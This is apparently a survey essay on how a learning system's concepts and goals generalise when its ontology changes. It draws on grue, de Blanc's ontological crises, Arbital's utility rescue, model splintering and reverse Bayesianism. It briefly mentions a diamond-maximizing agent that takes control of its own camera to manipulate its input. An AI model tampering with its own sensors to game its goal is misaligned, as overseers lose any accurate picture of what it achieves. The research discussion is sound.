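| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
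| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four players improved after practising with AlphaZero's solutions, though one said a plan was "not natural". In one puzzle, AlphaZero advanced pawns in front of its own king, which chess players normally avoid. The evidence is limited because there were few puzzles, they varied in difficulty, and no comparison group practised without the solutions. The results suggest that experts can learn some of a model's concepts, but these players were among the best in the world, and chess has clear rules for judging success.

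Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim recommend inventing words for such concepts, to teach models' concepts to people and people's concepts to models. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested invented words for seven simple concepts, including flattery and wrong answers. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the behaviour in the training examples, though the word for long answers closed only 36%. Gemma could also describe the words in English, and using these descriptions as instructions closed 83% of the gap.

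An invented word still has Goodman's problem, because it gets its meaning from a finite set of examples. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) describes a general test for whether a person and a model understand each other. We can translate the model's input into human terms and let the person draw a conclusion, or let the model draw a conclusion and then translate that. The two results should match. But a match on the training examples does not guarantee a match elsewhere, and checking every possible image of 100 black or white pixels would take 2^100 comparisons. We could check far fewer cases if a short list of concepts contained everything relevant to the task, but such lists are usually incomplete.

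### Asking which rule people meant

When a system's goal matches several things in its model of the world, Arbital recommends that the system ask its programmers rather than act on a weighted mixture of the possible meanings, especially if those meanings call for different plans.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* turns a similar idea into a training method. One network has two or more outputs, and each must fit the training labels. The method also trains the outputs to give statistically independent answers on unlabelled images from the new setting. Rewarding constant disagreement would not work, because an output that always gives the opposite answer relies on the same feature. People then label the images on which the outputs differ most, and the method keeps the most accurate output.

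In one test, every training image showed either a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. The intended rule was to classify the vehicle. When digits and vehicles were no longer paired this way, ordinary training did no better than guessing, while the new method was more than 75% accurate. A single label was enough to choose between the two outputs. In tests with birds and faces, the method did better with 4 extra labels than two other methods did with 128.

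Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that methods that learn several rules and then ask which is intended depend heavily on the unlabelled images, the network design and the pretraining. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points with a less suitable mixture of unlabelled images, and by up to 20 with the second-best choice of network design and pretraining. By changing only the unlabelled images, they could make one type of network succeed while another did no better than guessing, or the reverse. Learning more than two rules brought no meaningful improvement. Asking therefore weakens the requirement for a suitable vocabulary but does not remove it, because no question can select a rule the network never formed.

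The method also needs unlabelled examples on which the rules differ, and the jeweller has none before t. But the jeweller can answer a hypothetical question, such as which tray a green stone should go in if someone first examines it after t. Asking what colour new emeralds will be is harder, because nobody knows the answer. The diamond in the vault falls between these cases. People know what they would want the reporter to say if a perfect fake replaced the diamond, but the system would have to describe that case in terms they understand, which again requires a translation.

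A system could also be cautious without asking. Yudkowsky has proposed "conservative concepts", which cover the known examples and as little else as possible. A cautious sorting machine would put a stone in the right-hand tray only if it was both green and grue. No stone first examined after t is both, so the machine would set all those stones aside. This avoids mistakes by not generalizing. The most conservative concept would cover only the original examples, so a useful one has to balance caution against simplicity, and simplicity depends on the vocabulary.

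### Whose concepts count?

People's vocabularies differ. In the broadest comparisons in Muttenthaler and colleagues' study, a participant agreed with the majority of the others only about 62% of the time. The retrained models matched the majority more often than that. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that concepts may vary between individuals and cultures, and that human judgements contain mistakes which models should perhaps not copy.

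Designers' choices about what to measure are also contestable. As Deng and Varzi point out, an employer might use an IQ test to measure intelligence, or past managers' reviews to measure performance. A learning program treats these numbers as facts, even if the test is a poor measure or the managers were biased. The same definition of fairness can also have different consequences in different settings. One definition requires a program to have the same false positive rate for two groups. In hiring, a false positive gives a job to someone unsuitable, but in predicting reoffending, it may keep someone in jail who would not have committed another crime.

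People may even differ over their most general evaluative concepts. In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), the philosopher Matti Eklund considers communities whose words guide action just as "right" and "ought" do for us, but apply to different actions. One community's "ought" might apply to whatever produces the most happiness, and another's to whatever respects everyone's consent. Each community could follow its own word perfectly and make no factual mistakes, yet they would act differently.

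Eklund asks what could make one of these concepts better than the other. We can't settle this by asking which one people ought to use, because "ought" is one of the words in dispute and each community may answer in favour of its own concept. Muhlstein's description languages have a similar problem, since each is the simplest by its own measure.

One possible answer is that the role a word plays in guiding action determines what it refers to. The two communities' words would then apply to the same actions, and at least one community would be wrong about which actions those are. Another is that some evaluative concepts are objectively privileged, much as Lewis thought some properties are. If neither answer is right, there may be no neutral way to choose between the two meanings of "ought". No observation would settle the communities' disagreement in the way that examining new emeralds after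 t would settle one about green and grue.

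## What happens to goals when the learner's ontology changes

Even if people agree on a vocabulary and state a goal in it, a system that keeps learning may replace that vocabulary. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, and then the definition of its goal matches nothing in the model.

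An agent could avoid this problem by having goals only about its own sensory input, because the possible inputs stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because the agent might manipulate its input, like a diamond maximizer that takes control of its own camera.

### Concepts that split, move or disappear

An ontology shift can affect a concept in three ways.

- Refinement: one old concept splits into several. People before Newton had a single idea of heaviness, which physicists later divided into mass and weight.
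- Redrawing: the boundary of a concept moves. Ancient astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets, but not the Earth. After Copernicus, astronomers counted the Earth and left out the Sun and the Moon.
- Elimination: nothing matches the old concept. Many eighteenth-century chemists explained heat as a fluid called caloric, which does not exist.

An agent that aims to collect the heaviest stones would have to choose between mass and weight once it learned to distinguish them. One that aims to photograph every planet would have to decide whether the Sun still counts, and one that aims to fill a tank with caloric would find that caloric doesn't exist. Pärnpuu calls goals like the last one "warrantless" and compares them to looking for a sister who never existed.

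When a concept splits, there may be no fact about which of the new concepts people had been using. The philosopher Hartry Field argued this in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) with the example of "mass" in physics before relativity. Physicists then believed that an object's mass does not depend on its speed and that its momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity. In relativity, no single quantity fits both beliefs. Rest mass does not depend on speed, but multiplying it by velocity gives the wrong momentum. Relativistic mass, which is momentum divided by velocity, gives the right momentum but increases with speed. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes Field's view as the claim that the Newtonian word partially referred to both quantities and did not determinately refer to either.

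Field returned to the argument in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, adding the example of "heavier than" before Newton. People nearly always used this phrase for things at the Earth's surface, where mass and weight correlate almost perfectly, so their usage did not determine which of the two they meant. A claim using the phrase is still definitely true if it is true on both readings.

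| Claim in the old vocabulary | One reading | The other reading |
|---|---|---|
| A 3 kg stone on Earth is heavier than a 1 kg stone on Earth | True by mass | True by weight |
| A 3 kg stone on the Moon is heavier than a 1 kg stone on Earth | True by mass | False by weight |
| A particle at 60% of the speed of light is more massive than a stationary one with 10% more rest mass | True by relativistic mass | False by rest mass |

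Before Newton, mass and weight were as hard to tell apart as green and grue are before t. But "grue" seems absurd to almost everyone, while mass and weight are both useful concepts, so we cannot choose between mass and weight by dismissing one as unnatural.

Some philosophers of physics reply that "mass" meant rest mass all along, since rest mass, like Newtonian mass, has the same value for every observer. In *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, Rivat (2025) proposes judging whether a term refers by considering only the conditions where its theory was accurate. At 300 metres per second, rest mass and relativistic mass differ by less than one part in a trillion. This is a good reason to say that Newtonians were talking about something real, but an agent with a goal about mass would still need to know which quantity to use for fast particles.

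Field thinks our own scientific terms may be indeterminate too, because future physicists may find distinctions we miss. If so, a goal someone states today could already have two readings that nobody can tell apart.

### A map from new states to old ones

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, thought that there may be no language into which we could fully translate both an old theory and its successor. An agent can still look for the best approximate translation, and de Blanc's method is a way to find one.

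The method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes, and the agent receives a signal that depends on the new state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to every other. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each signal in each state. T₀ˣ and A₀ belong to the old model, and T₁ˣ and A₁ to the new one. Both models have the same actions and signals.

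De Blanc translates the goal with a stochastic map φ, which gives each new state a probability of corresponding to each old state. If U is the old utility function, the utility of a new state s is

(U∘φ)(s) = the sum of φ(o | s) × U(o) over all old states o.

Both models describe the same world, so φ should make them match as closely as possible. The method also uses a map φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse of φ. It chooses the two maps together to make four approximations as close as possible.

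1. φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give the new model's prediction.
2. φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ. The same should hold in the other direction.
3. A₀φ ≈ A₁. A new state and its translation should lead to the same signals.
4. A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀. So should an old state and its translation.

De Blanc measures the errors by Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, this is

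D(P‖Q) = the sum of P(i) × log(P(i)/Q(i)) over all outcomes i.

It is zero if the distributions are identical, and it becomes large if Q gives a low probability to outcomes that are likely under P. Here P is a model's own prediction and Q is the prediction by way of the other model. The method adds up the divergences for all states and actions and looks for the maps with the lowest total. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in the signal terms, which does not fit the sizes of the matrices. The version here follows the explanation in the text.)

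Suppose an agent stores medicine, and its model has a cold room with utility 1 and a warm room with utility 0. Its sensor reads "cold" 90% of the time in the cold room and 10% of the time in the warm one. The agent then learns there are three rooms. If we consider only the signals in the third approximation, exactly one φ fits perfectly.

| New room | Sensor reads "cold" | Probability of "old cold room" | Probability of "old warm room" | New utility |
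|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 90% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Warm | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The middle room gets 0.5 because an equal mixture of the old rooms would also make the sensor read "cold" half the time. Comparing how the agent moves between the rooms could change these numbers.

A utility of 0.5 means that the agent considers the middle room exactly as good as a coin toss between the other two. Whether this is right depends on the medicine. If it spoils anywhere except in the cold room, the middle room should have a utility of 0, and if it spoils only in the warm room, the middle room should have a utility of 1. The two models, and therefore φ, are the same in all these cases. The method can determine which old states a new state resembles, but not which resemblances matter for the goal.

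De Blanc tested the full method on an agent in a corridor with four positions. The agent could move left or right and see whether it was at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal was to stand at the right end. It then learned that the corridor had five positions. The best of ten computer searches from random maps matched each new end with the corresponding old end, and the new middle position about equally with the two old middle ones. The new utility was therefore 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

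In the agent's old model of the corridor, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same position. De Blanc grants that standing one step short of the new right end is also a faintly plausible reading of the goal, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought. The method maps the goal to the new right end because the agent can see the end. If the goal had been to stand three steps from the left end, perhaps under a lamp that the model did not include, the same mapping would have sent the agent to the wrong place.

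De Blanc also notes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends of the corridor, but the new middle position comes back as itself only 28% of the time. Translation would therefore preserve a goal about the middle less well than a goal about the ends.

### When only the labels differ

De Blanc requires φ to depend on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. This causes a problem if two old states have the same structure. Suppose an agent's model of a vault has one state for a real diamond, with utility 1, and another for a perfect fake, with utility 0. The camera shows the same picture in both. The agent can wait, which changes nothing, or swap the real diamond and the fake.

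If the agent adopts a new model with two states that behave in this way, φ can match "real" with either of them. Both matches give a total divergence of zero, and more data from the same camera will not settle which is right, but one preserves the goal and the other reverses it. Averaging the two gives both states a utility of 0.5, so the agent no longer cares which stone is in the vault.

Field discusses a mathematical case of this kind, taken from Robert Brandom, in which a community developed complex numbers separately from us and calls the two square roots of −1 "/" and "\" instead of i and −i. Any true statement of mathematics remains true if we exchange i and −i throughout, so Field concludes that neither symbol is the correct translation of i. Either translation works for mathematicians, but the owner of a diamond could lose a great deal if a learner's concepts were translated wrongly.

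To break the tie, the agent needs information that the two models leave out. It might remember which stone it put in the vault, or a jeweller might inspect the stone. Either, in effect, adds a signal that differs between the two states.

### Rescuing the utility function

De Blanc's method requires two complete models, which nobody has for concepts such as happiness or responsibility. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a simpler default: if something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should value what it consists of in the same way.

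The Arbital page gives the example of people who want the world to be warm, much as they want their friends to be happy. Physicists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Hot water still contains heat, and anyone who preferred warm summers to cold winters can go on doing so. Arbital argues that anyone who instead concludes that heat does not really exist, and that warmth was never worth wanting, has added a value judgement to the physics, namely that only the basic ingredients of the universe can be valuable.

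Arbital admits that consistency alone does not support this rule. A person's values would be consistent whether they stopped caring about warmth or valued the motion of particles. The rule is meant to appeal to people who are undecided and don't want to end up valuing nothing.

The rule is easiest to apply when the old concept still summarizes the new model well, as temperature does. Natural latents might identify other concepts that survive a change of theory this way. The rule is harder to apply when a concept splits. Suppose people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing. By default they would keep valuing both, but on learning how different the two are, they might decide they care about only one.

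When a concept disappears from the learner's ontology, Arbital distinguishes the original feeling from the theory built on it. Someone who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric might have concluded that caloric is what makes warmth good. That theory rested on a factual mistake. Once they learn that caloric doesn't exist, it therefore seems more sensible to go back to the original feeling about warmth and attach it to the motion of particles than to look for the thing most similar to caloric, perhaps electricity.

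Whether a concept has disappeared is not always clear. On causal theories of reference, a scientific term refers to whatever causes the effects that people introduced it to explain. "Caloric" might then refer to the motion of particles, in which case the concept would have been redrawn rather than lost. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, mentions the objection that such theories make it too easy for a term to refer to something. The choice of a theory of reference could determine whether an agent keeps its goal.

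Going back to the original feelings can also mean discarding too much. Arbital points out that Christian theology helped to inspire opposition to slavery. A person who lost their faith and rejected every belief that had depended on it might also reject the belief that all people have rights. The page doesn't settle which moral theories to keep.

When its ontology changes, an artificial agent may have no record of why it was given its goal. If its programmers tell it only to maximize caloric, the fluid once thought to be heat, nothing in the agent records that they wanted warmth. A language model has read many of the reasons people want to be warm, but it would also have to give those reasons priority over the stated goal.

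### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong calls similar changes "model splintering" in *"Generalised" models*. One of his examples is a Croatian communist who was a Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. These loyalties were compatible while Yugoslavia existed, but its collapse forced people to choose between them.

In the formal version, a model consists of features, the situations in which it applies, and probabilities that connect the features. A new model refines an old one if it covers all the old situations and is at least as good by some standard, such as accuracy. Let q be the function that turns a new situation into an old one by ignoring the new features. A new reward function R* extends the old reward function R if

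R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every new situation e that corresponds to an old one.

Suppose a machine receives a point for every red object and its model contains only colours. All the red objects are cubes and all the blue ones are eggs. When the machine's model later includes shapes, several rules extend the old reward equally well.

| Rule | Red cube | Blue egg | Red egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count red objects | 1 | 0 | 1 |
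| Count cubes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half a point for red, half for a cube | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The reward splinters if simple extensions of it clearly disagree about situations the new model allows, such as those with red eggs. Adding features does not always splinter the reward. For example, if every red object is still a cube, the three rules agree.

Without the word "simple" here, almost every reward would splinter, because "count red objects before t and blue ones afterwards" also fits everything before t. Whether a goal has splintered therefore depends on a measure of simplicity, which depends on a language.

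The order in which a machine learns things also matters. If it encounters red eggs while its model still contains only colours, it will count them as red objects, and may go on counting red objects after it learns about shapes. If it learns about shapes first, it has no basis for choosing "red" over "cube". Designers should therefore check whether a goal is ambiguous by comparing the newest model with the original training situations, not just with the previous model.

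When a reward splinters, the machine could ask people which extension they meant, or act cautiously until that is clear. Asking worked in the *Diversify and Disambiguate* experiment, where an old correlation between digits and vehicles no longer held. But the network could detect both digits and vehicles from the start, so the experiment did not test a learner that acquires a new concept after learning its goal.

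### Beliefs about new possibilities

An ontology shift also affects beliefs. Bayes's rule moves probability between possibilities that a learner already considers, but does not determine how much to give to one that has only just occurred to it. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013). If A and B are old possibilities, P the old probabilities and P⁺ the new ones, then

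P(A)/P(B) = P⁺(A)/P⁺(B).

For example, suppose someone expects tonight's film to be German with probability 2/3 and French with probability 1/3. They then realize it could be Italian and give that a probability of 0.1. The rule reduces German to 0.6 and French to 0.3, so German is still twice as likely as French.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that the rule fails if the new possibility is relevant to the old ones. Suppose you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, enter your best friend's house, and you suspect an affair. Someone then suggests that the two might be planning your surprise party. This should make an affair less likely compared with an innocent friendship, even though you had already considered both. Similarly, first hearing of special relativity changed how likely physicists thought it was that every observer would measure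 the same speed of light.

Steele and Stefánsson also consider a change that only divides old possibilities more finely. In their example, someone wonders whether a film is a thriller or a comedy, and then realizes that its language could be easy or difficult. They expect easy language because the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and they associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely.

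*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020) uses two examples to show that the rule can fail even when it is restricted to pairs of old possibilities for which the new one is not evidence either way.

- You are staying in a flat with Bob, who is a tenant, and his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and think that each is equally likely to be the singer. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.
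- Someone is about to toss a fair coin. You think that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some coins have Stonehenge on that side instead.

In both cases an old possibility, "a tenant" or "tails", turns out to include a new one. If we give the new possibility a probability of 0.2, the sensible results are as follows.

| Example | The alternative | The familiar version | The new version |
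|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | Landlord: 0.4 | Bob: 0.4 | Another tenant: 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads: 0.5 | Lion: 0.3 | Stonehenge: 0.2 |

In the shower example, the landlord stays as likely as Bob but becomes less likely than "a tenant". In the coin example, heads stays as likely as tails but becomes more likely than the lion. The original rule would keep all these ratios fixed, which is possible only if the new versions have zero probability. The restricted rule handles the shower correctly, but for the coin it keeps heads as likely as the lion, so it would lower the probability of heads to 0.4 and raise that of tails to 0.6, although the coin is fair.

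The two examples have the same form but different answers, so no purely formal rule can get both right. This matters for any predicate projected before the change. "Tails" and "lion" applied to the same outcomes in the old ontology, just as "green" and "grue" apply to the same things before t. The old probabilities do not determine whether "tails" or "lion" should keep its probability ratio to "heads". Goals have the same ambiguity, since a gambler who wanted tails and one who wanted the lion would have made the same bets before they heard about Stonehenge.

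Steele and Stefánsson's version of the rule also depends on which propositions count as basic. They acknowledge that "French" might be basic in one language and "French or German" in another, but they do not consider this a problem because they think an agent's basic propositions are part of how it understands the world.

Mahtani suggests that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. You would be astonished to meet another tenant in Bob's small flat if you had often stayed there and nobody had mentioned one, but you would not be astonished to meet one on your first visit to a large shared house. These dispositions could explain how your probabilities change. People may have similar dispositions about their goals, so that the gambler would know at once whether Stonehenge counts as a win. An artificial agent would have such dispositions only if its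 design or training provided them, and they might differ from ours.

Other philosophers have tried to save more of the Bayesian approach. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates revising the set of possibilities from extending beliefs to the revised set, and argues that we need a theory of the revision before we can define a rule such as reverse Bayesianism. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that ordinary Bayesianism can handle new possibilities if we treat them as refinements of old ones. On that view, the possibility that the film is Italian was already part of "something else". The learner must then have given "something else" some probability beforehand, and must still decide how to divide that probability.

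### Do trained models keep their values?

No one seems to have directly tested whether a trained model's values survive a change in its ontology. The closest evidence is about other kinds of behaviour. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, for example, an OLMo3 model temporarily continued patterns instead of doing arithmetic. Further training can therefore change how a model generalizes, but choosing between arithmetic and a pattern doesn't involve values.

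A direct test could use a concept that splits into two. Researchers could train a small model to prefer heavier objects in a simulated world where mass and weight always go together, then teach it physics in which they can differ, without further rewards. They could then see whether it prefers mass, weight or neither. Repeating the test with different initial parameters would show whether the result depends on chance. A second group of models could learn the physics first and the preference afterwards. If the two groups chose differently, the order of learning would have affected the goal, as it does for the machine that counts red objects.
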